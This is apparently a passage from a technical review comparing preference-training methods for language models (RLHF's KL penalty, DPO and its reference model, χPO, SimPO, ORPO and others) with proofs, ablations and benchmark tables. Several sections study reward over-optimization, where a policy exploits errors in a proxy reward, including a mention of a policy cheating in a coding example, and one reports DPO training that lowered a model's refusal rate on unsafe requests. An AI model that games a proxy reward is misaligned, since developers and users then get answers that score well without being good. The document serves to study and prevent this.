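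The proof constructs the policy by taking all responses with a proxy reward above a high threshold t and raising their total probability to c/t. Since each has a reward above t, together they contribute at least c to the average proxy reward. The KL is roughly c/t times the logarithm of one over their original total probability. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL approaches zero as t rises.

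In the first two rows of the table below, the reference produces a reward above x with probability 1/x³, for x ≥ 1. In the other rows, its rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The constant c is 10 throughout.

| Distribution of rewards | Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Gain in average reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
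| Heavy tail | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| Normal | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 5,000 |
| Normal | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 5,000,000 |

The policy in the second row writes like the reference 99.999% of the time, so its users would hardly notice a difference, yet its average proxy reward has risen from 1.5 to 16.5. When rewards are normally distributed, raising the average by 10 points requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats, and shifting the whole distribution upwards achieves that minimum.

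The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think KL is more likely to grow along with the reward, which would allow true improvement. They expect worse results when a controller holds KL at a fixed target, as in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, because a policy can then raise its reward by exploiting errors more severely without moving further from the reference.

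The study also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, scored 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normal. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found little to exploit. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have gained only 0.026 points of reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference. These results make the published theorem's worst case less worrying, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and both reward models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

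Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out the construction. A reward of 0 or 1 for a maths answer has no tail, and a policy within 0.02 nats of the reference can raise its average reward by at most 0.1. The checker can still be wrong, but no single response can dominate the average.

Kwa and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for light-tailed errors. If the errors are also independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as β approaches zero. This is plausible because the closed-form optimum multiplies a response's probability by exp( (utility + error) / β ), which separates into a factor for utility and a factor for error. When the two are independent, the error factor doesn't change how the policy selects for utility.

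This is an odd defence of the anchor, because under these assumptions a weaker penalty always gives higher true utility and a stronger one prevents no damage. Kwa and colleagues think independence fails in practice, and they suspect this is why people observe over-optimization with reward models that look light-tailed.

They illustrate the failure with true utilities that follow a normal distribution. The proxy reward is exactly right except for responses within one standard deviation of the average, where it has normally distributed errors with a variance of 4. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet as selection favors ever higher proxy rewards, the average true utility of the selected responses falls back to the average for all responses, because more and more of them are mediocre responses with large positive errors.

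### A penalty that matches the reward model's errors

A reward model trained on a fixed dataset can make larger errors on the new policy's responses than on the reference's, and bounding the damage requires knowing how much larger. To bound this increase, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the coverage coefficient, which is the ratio of policy to reference probability, averaged over the policy's responses. It equals 1 when the two models are identical.

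By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on the policy's responses is at most

√( coverage coefficient × mean squared error on the reference's responses )

If the mean squared error is 0.01, a coverage coefficient of 4 limits the average error to 0.2. A coefficient of 10,000 limits it only to 10, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. The policy in the earlier example was only 4.6 nats from the reference, but its coverage coefficient is about 2.5 × 10¹⁹, so limiting KL doesn't limit the coverage coefficient.

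Penalizing the chi-squared divergence limits the coverage coefficient, because the two are equal up to a shift and a scaling. Huang and colleagues add this divergence to the KL penalty and derive a new loss as DPO does. Their method, χPO, replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z is the ratio of policy to reference probability, and clips the result. For rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy raises a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, up to a constant. With KL alone, the factor can reach exp(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these two expressions equal 11 and about 22,000.

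The main theorem concerns how many preference pairs are needed to do nearly as well as some other policy. For χPO, this number grows with that policy's own coverage coefficient, whereas for DPO it depends on the worst coverage coefficient among all the policies that the network could represent. The main step of the proof shows that a policy trained with χPO maximizes its own implicit reward minus the combined penalty. The penalty then offsets the overestimated rewards on poorly covered responses.

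Huang and colleagues give an example with four responses, to which the reference gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.4. Their true rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The dataset happens to contain neither of the two rare responses, so a fitted reward may confuse them and assign the 1 to the third response instead of the second. At β = 0.1, optimizing this mistaken reward gives:

| Policy | Probability of the safe first response | Probability of the overrated third response | True expected reward |
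|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| χPO | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

DPO lowers the probability of both responses in the dataset and moves nearly all of the probability to a response that nobody compared. A larger β corrects much of this. At β = 0.5, DPO's true expected reward is 0.33, so the gap at the best β is small in this example. Huang and colleagues prove that the gap becomes important as the dataset grows and the rare responses become rarer, because no choice of β then lets DPO learn at a comparable rate.

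Several assumptions behind the guarantee are doubtful for language models. The pairs must come from the reference model, but developers often use datasets collected earlier from other models. The network must be able to represent the optimal policy, and training must find the best fit. The best β depends on a coverage coefficient that nobody knows. The bound contains a factor of exp(2R), which is about 22,000 for rewards that range over five points. The theorem is a good reason to prefer one penalty over another, but developers can't use it to work out how many pairs they need.

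It also concerns training on a fixed dataset. A developer who can collect new labels during training, as Ziegler and colleagues did, can improve the reward instead of strengthening the penalty.

### Why DPO's log-ratio does not limit KL

χPO, like DPO, evaluates its penalty only on the responses in the dataset. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that this can leave the policy arbitrarily far from the reference even when DPO has learned the rewards almost perfectly.

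Suppose the reference produces A and B with probability 0.5 each and never produces C. A and B both have a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. A policy with probabilities (0.452, 0.452, 0.095) for A, B and C gives A and B implicit rewards of −0.01 each, so its error is only 0.01 on everything the reference produces. But it produces C almost 10% of the time, so its KL from the reference is infinite. Azar and colleagues' example had already shown that the *difference* between two implicit rewards doesn't determine the remaining probabilities, and this example shows that knowing each implicit reward to within a small error doesn't determine them either.

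A real language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero. If the reference gave C a log-probability of −100, the KL would be about 9 nats instead of infinite. DPO can exclude such outcomes only under what Song and colleagues call global coverage, which requires that no policy gives any response more than a fixed multiple of its reference probability. For long responses, that multiple must be astronomically large.

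RLHF limits the KL from the reference if the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. The reference has a KL of zero, so the optimal policy's expected reward must exceed the reference's by at least β × KL. Otherwise, the reference would have a better objective value. The difference in reward can't exceed 2R, so the KL can't exceed 2R/β. The assumption of bounded scores is realistic because developers commonly clip or normalize them. However, the bound applies to the optimal policy, which PPO may not reach.

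At R = 1 and β = 0.02, the limit is 100 nats, which is more than enough for the policy to always cheat in the coding example. Song and colleagues must also assume that no policy within this limit makes any response too many times more probable than the reference does before they can guarantee quality. They acknowledge that this factor can grow exponentially with KL. They show that RLHF controls the distance from the reference and DPO does not, but not that the distance allowed by typical settings is safe.

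The researchers also tested the idea by adding a KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy to the DPO loss. They called the method Hybrid Preference Optimization, or HyPO. It is unrelated to the HyPO of Yuan and colleagues, which edits negative reference margins. On Reddit summaries, the penalty reduced the KL from the reference from 45 to 27 nats for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 69 to 49 for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred the larger model's summaries 50.5% of the time, up from 44.4% with DPO alone. When the researchers trained the larger model for five epochs instead of one, the penalty again kept it closer to the reference than DPO alone did. These are small models from 2023, but in these tests the reference in the DPO loss did not keep the policy as close as adding a penalty on fresh samples did.

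## Ablations: weakening and deleting the reference in DPO

Liu and colleagues tested what the reference contributes to DPO by weakening it and by deleting it, while leaving the rest of the training setup alone. They used two seven-billion-parameter models from 2023: the SFT checkpoint of the chat model Zephyr (built on Mistral 7B) and Tulu 2 (built on Llama 2). They trained each for three epochs (passes through the data) on UltraFeedback and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on validation pairs.

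They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 804 instructions. GPT-4 judges whether the model's answer to each instruction is better than one written by GPT-4. The score is the percentage of wins, corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers.

### Lowering β

The scores for different values of β were:

| β | Mistral | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
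| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate |

Zephyr and Tulu 2 had both used β = 0.1. Lowering β, which weakens the constraint to stay near the reference, improved results up to a point. Halving Mistral's best β lowered its score by almost four points. Tulu 2 fell below its starting score at 0.01, and its output degenerated at 0.005. The smaller Qwen2 1.5B also did best at 0.02, and its output degenerated at 0.001.

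Small differences in the table mean little. If every comparison were a simple win or loss, a score of 16% on 804 instructions would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. The published Zephyr model, which also used β = 0.1 but came from the end of training, scored 13.42, against 14.03 for Liu and colleagues' version. However, the decline at the smallest values of β appears in both models and is probably real.

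A very small β probably causes trouble because the gradient still gives substantial weight to pairs the policy has already learned. Suppose training has raised a pair's policy margin by 100. At β = 0.1, the pair's weight has fallen to 0.00005, so it has almost no further influence, but at β = 0.005 its weight is still 0.38. DPO with a tiny β therefore resembles the unweighted loss that made the language model degenerate in the original DPO paper. The sweep is good evidence that training must slow down on learned pairs, but a reference-free loss also slows down on them.

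### Deleting the reference

To test the effect of deleting the reference, Liu and colleagues compared three losses on Mistral, including DPO and DPO without the reference. Each loss used its own best β.

The third loss kept a reference probability but computed it without the prompt, as the probability the SFT model gives to the response alone. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response given the prompt, divided by its probability without the prompt, is proportional to the probability of the prompt given the response. This loss therefore favours responses from which the prompt would be easy to guess.

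| Loss | Best β | Score | Average length in tokens | Pairs the policy ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | 7.57 | 205 | 43.5% |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 359 | 60.5% |
| No reference | 100 | 12.84 | 745 | 69.7% |
| Reference without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 389 | 60.2% |

The model trained without a reference achieved about 60% of DPO's improvement. It scored 3.4 points less than DPO at its best β, but only 0.45 points less than DPO at β = 0.05, so a developer who chose β poorly could lose almost as much as one who deleted the reference. By the same rough calculation as before, 3.4 points is about twice the standard error of the difference. That standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, and the table gives only one score per loss.

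The best β without a reference was 10,000 times DPO's. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss needs a large β because higher entropy helps prevent degeneration. A large β also concentrates the gradient almost entirely on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. At β = 100, a pair with a policy margin of −0.05 has a weight of 0.99 in the gradient, and one with a margin of +0.05 has a weight of 0.01.

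This would explain why the policy trained without a reference ranks the most pairs correctly. It may also explain the long answers, because the preferred response is longer in many of the wrongly ranked pairs.

Using a reference that isn't given the prompt largely avoided this problem, with answers averaging only 30 tokens longer than DPO's. A long response has a low log-probability with or without the prompt, so subtracting either log-probability removes much of the effect of length. The reference margin therefore seems to work largely by compensating for length. DPO still scored 2.6 points higher, perhaps partly because its reference also carries information about how well each response fits its prompt.

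The choice of β also affected how DPO compared with ORPO, a reference-free method that adds ordinary supervised training on the preferred responses. ORPO scored 14.7, better than the published Zephyr model but worse than DPO at β = 0.01. Liu and colleagues took ORPO's score from the public leaderboard and tuned only DPO themselves.

These experiments are the closest to a pure deletion test, but they are narrow. The deletion test used one 7B model, one dataset and one automatic judge, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test larger models or ask people to rate the answers. They deliberately left out the length normalization and extra supervised terms that other reference-free methods rely on. Deleting the reference without replacing it made this model worse, but the experiments don't show whether some other change could restore its performance.

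### How much of the loss is due to length

A language model ends its response by producing an end-of-sequence token. Liu and colleagues compared token probabilities before and after DPO and found that the probabilities of a small share of tokens had changed far more than the rest. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token had lost the most probability. It lost more at smaller values of β, and the answers generally became longer.

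DPO can make such a concentrated change because its loss contains only the total log-probability of each response. Lowering one token's log-probability by 10 changes that total as much as lowering 100 tokens' by 0.1 each. But a drop of 10 makes that one token about 22,000 times less likely, which changes the model's behaviour a great deal if the token ends the response.

Without a reference, the probabilities of the end-of-sequence token became more extreme but differed less between the ends of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO models, which were trained with a reference, had learned more about where a good answer stops. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reference helps stabilize the model's behaviour. However, they averaged these measurements over several values of β, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reference less cleanly than the table of best scores does.

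Later work shows that DPO's performance can depend heavily on the length of its training responses. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training a 7B Mistral model. DPO's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.9 to 24.7. The score of SimPO, which has no reference model, rose from 20.0 to 24.2, so its seven-point lead over DPO disappeared.

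Shorter training examples alone did not produce this gain. When the researchers shortened both responses by the same proportion, DPO scored at most 17.2. SimPO differs from DPO in more than the reference, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of deleting it. But equalizing lengths changed DPO's score by almost 12 points, more than three times the effect of deleting the reference in Liu and colleagues' test. A fair ablation would have to control length both with and without the reference.

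In one ablation on newer models, the method even scored better without a reference. *AMoPO* (2025) introduced a reference-free method that trains for several objectives at once and divides log-probabilities by length. Adding a reference lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 58.5% to 43.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 63.9% to 58.5% for the 14B version. Scores on two other chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, also fell.

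This ablation has the usual problem in reverse, because the researchers added the reference to a method designed to work without one. Still, the result shows that a reference doesn't always help in preference training. Removing the length normalization instead hurt the 7B model about as much, lowering its win rate to 40.5%.

### Correct rewards, wrong rankings

DPO can treat a pair as correctly ordered even when the policy gives the rejected response the higher probability, so two accuracies are worth measuring. Implicit-reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher log-ratio of policy to reference probability. Ranking accuracy is the share in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability.

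In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues found ranking accuracies below 60% for open models on most common preference datasets. On one set of pairs with several human labels each, Tulu 2 ranked 41.9% correctly before DPO and 42.1% afterwards. Accuracies can fall below 50% because people often prefer longer responses, which tend to have lower total log-probabilities. With log-probabilities divided by length, Tulu 2's accuracy after DPO was 53%.

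They also tracked individual pairs during training. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the rankings that Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, initially got wrong. Most of the drop in loss came from pairs the model already ranked correctly.

The loss on a wrongly ranked pair starts at 0.69 and must fall well below that before the policy ranks the pair correctly. At β = 0.1, it must fall to 0.31 for a pair with a reference margin of −10, and to 0.007 for a pair with a margin of −50. This is the premature satisfaction that Yuan and colleagues object to, measured by the loss instead of the gradient weight.

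But the anchor's strength alone doesn't explain the low accuracy. Chen and colleagues calculated that, for Zephyr and Tulu 2, a policy at the exact optimum of the DPO objective would rank at least 90% of pairs correctly at every β they considered. The actual figure was 42%. Real runs end far from the optimum, and changing more rankings would require training well past the point of overfitting.

Higher ranking accuracy isn't necessarily desirable either. Liu and colleagues measured both accuracies in their β sweep. The figures for Mistral were:

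| β | Implicit-reward accuracy | Ranking accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.03 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.06 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.25 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.36 |

Tulu 2 ranked pairs most accurately, at 68%, when β was 0.005. However, that setting also gave the worst answers, and the output had degenerated. Critics are therefore right that the reference stops DPO from ranking pairs correctly, but this is a weak reason to remove it.

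Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by multiplying the reference margin in the DPO loss by a factor γ, where 1 gives ordinary DPO and 0 deletes the reference. They trained Pythia 2.8B at nine values of γ from 0 to 2, then had GPT-4 judge the answers to 500 training prompts.

Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the weights stayed close to the starting checkpoint. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The two measures also agreed better at larger values of γ. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the general text-writing ability that the model acquired in pretraining.

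This supports staying near the starting point, but it is not strong evidence that only a reference can keep the policy there. All the runs used the settings that had worked best for ordinary DPO, including its β. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that the best β can be vastly different without a reference.

### Both responses can become less likely

The DPO loss can fall while the probabilities of both the preferred and the dispreferred response fall too. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability during DPO training. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may be good or bad.

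They reduced the problem to one prompt, a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with in one token. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on that prompt. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03. The drop was harmless because the tokens that gained probability were variants such as lowercase "yes".

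Other pairs had worse results. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. These figures are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Razin and colleagues saw similar effects with IPO and with models that had not had SFT first.

This happens because the network scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token, and DPO moves the state along the difference between the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and that along this direction "Yes" lies at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Moving the state by +1 raises the score of "No" by 1 relative to "Never", as intended, but it also raises "Yes" by 2 relative to "No". The more similar the preferred and rejected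 responses are, the more their common part cancels out, and the direction that remains may favour something else.

The same thing can happen in safety training. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied with the requests.

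The displacement occurred in these DPO runs even though they used a reference. Razin and colleagues' analysis treats the reference as part of the loss's shape, which affects the size of each pair's update but not its direction, so neither keeping nor deleting it would remove the cause. Filtering out pairs whose two responses had very similar internal representations helped more than adding a supervised term to the loss.

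A falling probability is not always a bad sign, though. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that developers often fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses before running DPO. If the reference then matches the distribution of those responses, the average log-ratio of policy to reference on them is approximately

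−KL(reference ‖ policy)

The policy therefore cannot change without some decrease. In the experiments, win rates first improved as the average log-ratio on preferred responses fell, then declined once it had fallen too far.

### Quality against distance from the reference

In their main experiments, Rafailov and colleagues measured how answer quality changes as DPO moves a policy away from the reference. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. SLiC uses the same log-ratios as DPO in a loss that becomes zero once a pair reaches a fixed margin. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

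For all three methods, the win rate first rose with the KL from the reference and then fell. This is over-optimization without a separate reward model. A formula that other researchers had fitted to RLHF also described these results well:

quality = d × (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL and a and b are fitted constants

Larger models were less prone to the decline. The 1B model moved furthest from the reference at a given β and began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO stayed closer than DPO at the same β, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimization. The IPO results agree with Azar and colleagues' argument that a finite target for each margin makes the anchor more effective. Correcting for length changed the relation between KL and win rate but did not remove the decline.

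For DPO and SLiC, implicit-reward accuracy during training had almost no relation to the win rate, so it was little help in predicting the decline. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the many responses missing from the dataset, because the loss doesn't determine their probabilities. They illustrated this with a small recurrent network that chose paths through a tree. After training on a single preference between two paths, it often gave substantial probability to paths absent from its training data. Repeated DPO runs with the same β distributed that probability differently.

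In the language-model experiments, most runs with a weak anchor reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the epoch. After that, the KL kept growing and the summaries got worse, even though the reference remained in the loss throughout. Saving an earlier checkpoint would have avoided much of the damage.

This is evidence for limiting how far the policy moves. A developer could do that with a larger β, IPO's finite target or earlier stopping. Every run had a reference, so the experiments can't show whether a reference-free loss would do as well if training stopped at the right moment.

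## Method comparisons: preference training without a reference

In their deletion test, Liu, Liu and Cohan removed the reference from DPO without replacing it. Reference-free methods change the rest of the loss as well. Such methods are about as old as DPO. Two early ones, described in the survey by Liu and colleagues, are SLiC-HF and RRHF, which compare the policy's own log-probabilities for better and worse responses and add supervised training on a good response. Later methods include SimPO, CPO, ORPO and SimPER. SimPO usually beats DPO on chat benchmarks, and people often cite this as evidence that preference training doesn't need a reference.

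### Four losses

Let a(y) be the policy's average log-probability per token of a response, which is its log-probability divided by its length |y|. Let p(y) be the exponential of a(y), a typical token probability between 0 and 1. The losses for one preference pair are:

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| SimPO | −log σ( β a(y⁺) − β a(y⁻) − γ ) |
| CPO | −log σ( β × policy margin ) − λ log π(y⁺) |
| ORPO | −log p(y⁺) − λ log σ( log[ p(y⁺)/(1−p(y⁺)) ] − log[ p(y⁻)/(1−p(y⁻)) ] ) |
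| SimPER | p(y⁻) − p(y⁺) |

SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length, then subtracts a constant target margin γ from the difference between the two averages. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens and a log-probability of −240, while the rejected one has 100 tokens and −100. The policy margin is −140, so the pair is badly misordered by raw log-probability. DPO corrects for this by subtracting the reference margin, which is also −140 at the start of training. SimPO instead compares the averages, −0.8 and −1.0, so the preferred response already scores higher. It replaces whatever else the reference margin captured about the pair with γ, which is the same for every pair.

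*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) used β = 2 and γ = 1.6 for one of its models. With these values, a pair's weight in the gradient falls to one half when the preferred response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by γ/β, or 0.8 nats. The preferred response's tokens are then typically 2.2 times as probable as the rejected one's. Because SimPO's β multiplies an average, a β of 2 for 300-token responses corresponds to about 0.007 on the total log-probability, which is close to DPO's 0.01.

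CPO (contrastive preference optimization) first succeeded in machine translation. Its loss is the DPO loss without the reference model, plus λ times the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response. Averaged over the data, the supervised loss equals the KL divergence from the distribution of preferred responses to the policy, plus a constant. It therefore pulls the policy towards the preferred responses in the dataset, whereas a KL penalty pulls it towards the starting checkpoint. It also discourages training from reducing the loss by making both responses less likely, which DPO allows. CPO does not correct for length.

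ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) also has a likelihood term, but it averages over tokens and compares odds instead of probabilities. It was designed to replace supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training with a single stage, so there is no SFT checkpoint to serve as a reference.

SimPER, a method from 2025, has no β, γ or λ to tune. Its safeguard is that p(y), the typical token probability of a response, always stays between 0 and 1. The gradient that pushes a rejected response down is proportional to p(y⁻), so it is ten times weaker when p(y⁻) is 0.05 than when it is 0.5. DPO's gradient also shrinks on pairs the model has learned, but it depends on how far the model has shifted from the reference.

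### SimPO's results and ablations

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the "base" settings, they fine-tuned a pretrained model themselves, then trained it on UltraFeedback. In the "instruct" settings, they started from a public chat model and had a reward model rank that model's own responses to the UltraFeedback prompts. SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings.

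CPO and ORPO scored below DPO in all four. They have no reference either, so its absence can't be what puts SimPO ahead. The ablations point to length:

| Loss | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Removing length normalization lowered scores by 9.6 and 13.0 points, and removing the margin lowered them by 4.7 and 1.2. Models trained without length normalization wrote long, repetitive text and scored worse than DPO. Their loss function is close to the one in the deletion test, and on Mistral base they trailed DPO by a similar amount, 3.2 points compared with 3.4 in that test.

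Meng and colleagues also measured the correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. These results support the earlier suggestion that the reference margin partly corrects for length, and they suggest that dividing by length corrects for it more thoroughly.

The margin γ needs tuning. As it increased, the policy ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. Ranking accuracy predicted answer quality equally poorly in the DPO experiments.

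SimPO cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation, which doesn't compute the reference margins in advance.

### The same comparison elsewhere

Yuan and colleagues ran both methods again with a small, equal-sized search for each: two learning rates and two values of β. Their scores were:

| Setting | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO |
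|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base | 22.6 | 27.3 | 7.9 | 11.2 |
| Mistral 7B instruct | 35.1 | 38.4 | 15.4 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3 8B base | 24.3 | 30.7 | 23.0 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | 40.9 | 46.0 | 31.5 | 32.1 |
| HelpSteer2 data | 16.2 | 18.6 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 50.4 | 52.1 | 35.5 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.9 | 33.7 | 28.8 | 33.8 |

The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled, and SimPO leads on all of them. It also leads on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder questions scored without length control, except with Mistral-Nemo 12B. With that model, DPO leads by 1.6 points, which is less than the standard error of either score (about 2 points). DPO also leads with Mistral-Nemo on AlpacaEval 2 without length control, by 49.2 to 46.4. Mistral-Nemo is the largest model in the table, but one model is not enough to show that SimPO's advantage shrinks with size.

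SimPO's lead over DPO is repeatable, but the scores depend heavily on who ran the experiment. Meng and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both used DPO to train the same Mistral base model on the same datasets, but their models scored 15.1 and 22.6 respectively on the same benchmark. That 7.5-point gap is larger than SimPO's 4.7-point lead over DPO in Yuan and colleagues' runs, and their DPO model scored higher than Meng and colleagues' SimPO model.

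Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, compared all four reference-free methods with DPO. They also introduced a fifth, IRPO, with and without length normalization. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores were:

| Method | Llama 3 instruct | Llama 3 instruct, better labels | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.0 | 46.6 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
| SimPO | 43.5 | 50.7 | 21.8 | 32.8 |
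| CPO | 28.1 | 32.7 | 11.3 | 25.1 |
| ORPO | 27.0 | 35.7 | 15.1 | 24.2 |
| SimPER | 37.2 | 41.8 | 13.2 | 24.5 |
| IRPO | 40.0 | 48.3 | 12.9 | 28.1 |
| IRPO, length-normalized | 41.3 | 52.3 | 17.8 | 28.0 |

SimPER scored one to five points below DPO, a modest deficit for a method that requires tuning only the learning rate. The two Llama columns differ in the reward model that labelled the pairs. Switching to the better labels raised DPO's score by 7.6 points, while switching from DPO to SimPO on the original labels raised the score by 4.5. DPO with the better labels therefore outscored SimPO with the original ones.

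### Is the missing reference the reason?

SimPO and DPO differ in several ways at once. SimPO divides by length, which changes the offset and also divides each response's gradient by its length. In the example with a 300-token preferred response and a 100-token rejected one, each preferred token gets a third of the gradient weight that each rejected token gets. This effect is separate from that of the reference, which changes only the weight of the pair as a whole.

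The methods also received different amounts of tuning. Meng and colleagues' search ranges allow 12 combinations of learning rate and β for DPO, and 48 combinations of learning rate, β and γ for SimPO. Yuan and colleagues removed most of this imbalance and SimPO still outperformed DPO, so the difference in tuning doesn't fully explain SimPO's advantage. But neither group tried a β below 0.01 for DPO.

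Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues tried lower values of β in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025). They compared eight methods from the same SFT checkpoint, testing at least six values of β per method and usually several learning rates. DPO's best β was 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B. With this tuning, most of the differences between methods shrank. On Reddit summaries with Llama 3.2 3B, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO had win rates between 90.2% and 91.6% against the comparison summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. On Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, DPO scored 19.0, IPO 19.1, ORPO 20.9 and SimPO 21.5, with overlapping confidence intervals of about two points on either side. They tested SimPO at only one learning rate in the Llama 3.1 8B runs, so the search didn't favour it.

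Whether a loss compares the two responses with each other mattered more than whether it uses a reference. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO all compare them, because their preference losses depend only on the difference between two scores. The other four methods push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately, and they scored between 13.5 and 17.3 on Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B. Three of those four have a reference. Of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, this split gave the largest gap on every benchmark score for this model. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that scoring responses separately uses some of the model's capacity to raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't improve their order.

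On Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning, ORPO scored 13.4 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with its likelihood term and 24.1 without it, while DPO scored 23.4. Each version used its own best learning rate. The version without the term has no reference model or target margin, but it still averages log-probabilities over tokens. It did slightly worse than DPO on Arena-Hard, at 15.3 compared with 17.5. Training without a reference therefore doesn't require a likelihood term, at least for chat quality and when the model has already had supervised fine-tuning.

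However, this comparison doesn't separate the reference from length normalization, because Gorbatovski and colleagues kept each method's original form. SimPO and ORPO divide by length, and DPO and IPO don't. A cleaner comparison would use length-normalized DPO, the loss with which the Allen Institute for AI trained its Tulu 3 models in 2024:

−log σ( β × [ a(y⁺) − a(y⁻) ] − β × [ a_ref(y⁺) − a_ref(y⁻) ] )

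Here a_ref is the average log-probability under the reference. SimPO replaces the second term of this loss with a constant, γ. Comparing the two methods with equal tuning would show whether a separate offset for each pair works better than a constant. Tulu 3's use of this loss shows that developers can combine length normalization with a reference, but not which of them produces the gain.

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap* reports that SimPO's lead disappeared when responses were truncated so that both in a pair had the same length. Together with the ablation in the SimPO paper, this is good evidence that most of SimPO's usual lead comes from how it handles length.

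IRPO's loss has the form of DPO's, but the offset for each pair comes from a discriminator, a second network trained to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. If the discriminator gives the preferred response a 0.8 probability of being preferred and the rejected response 0.3, the offset is ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 2.2. The more clearly the discriminator separates the two responses, the larger the policy margin must be. Jang and colleagues derive this loss from an RLHF objective whose KL penalty is measured from the policy that wrote the preferred responses. IRPO therefore has no reference language model, but that policy serves as an anchor in the derivation, and training still needs a second network.

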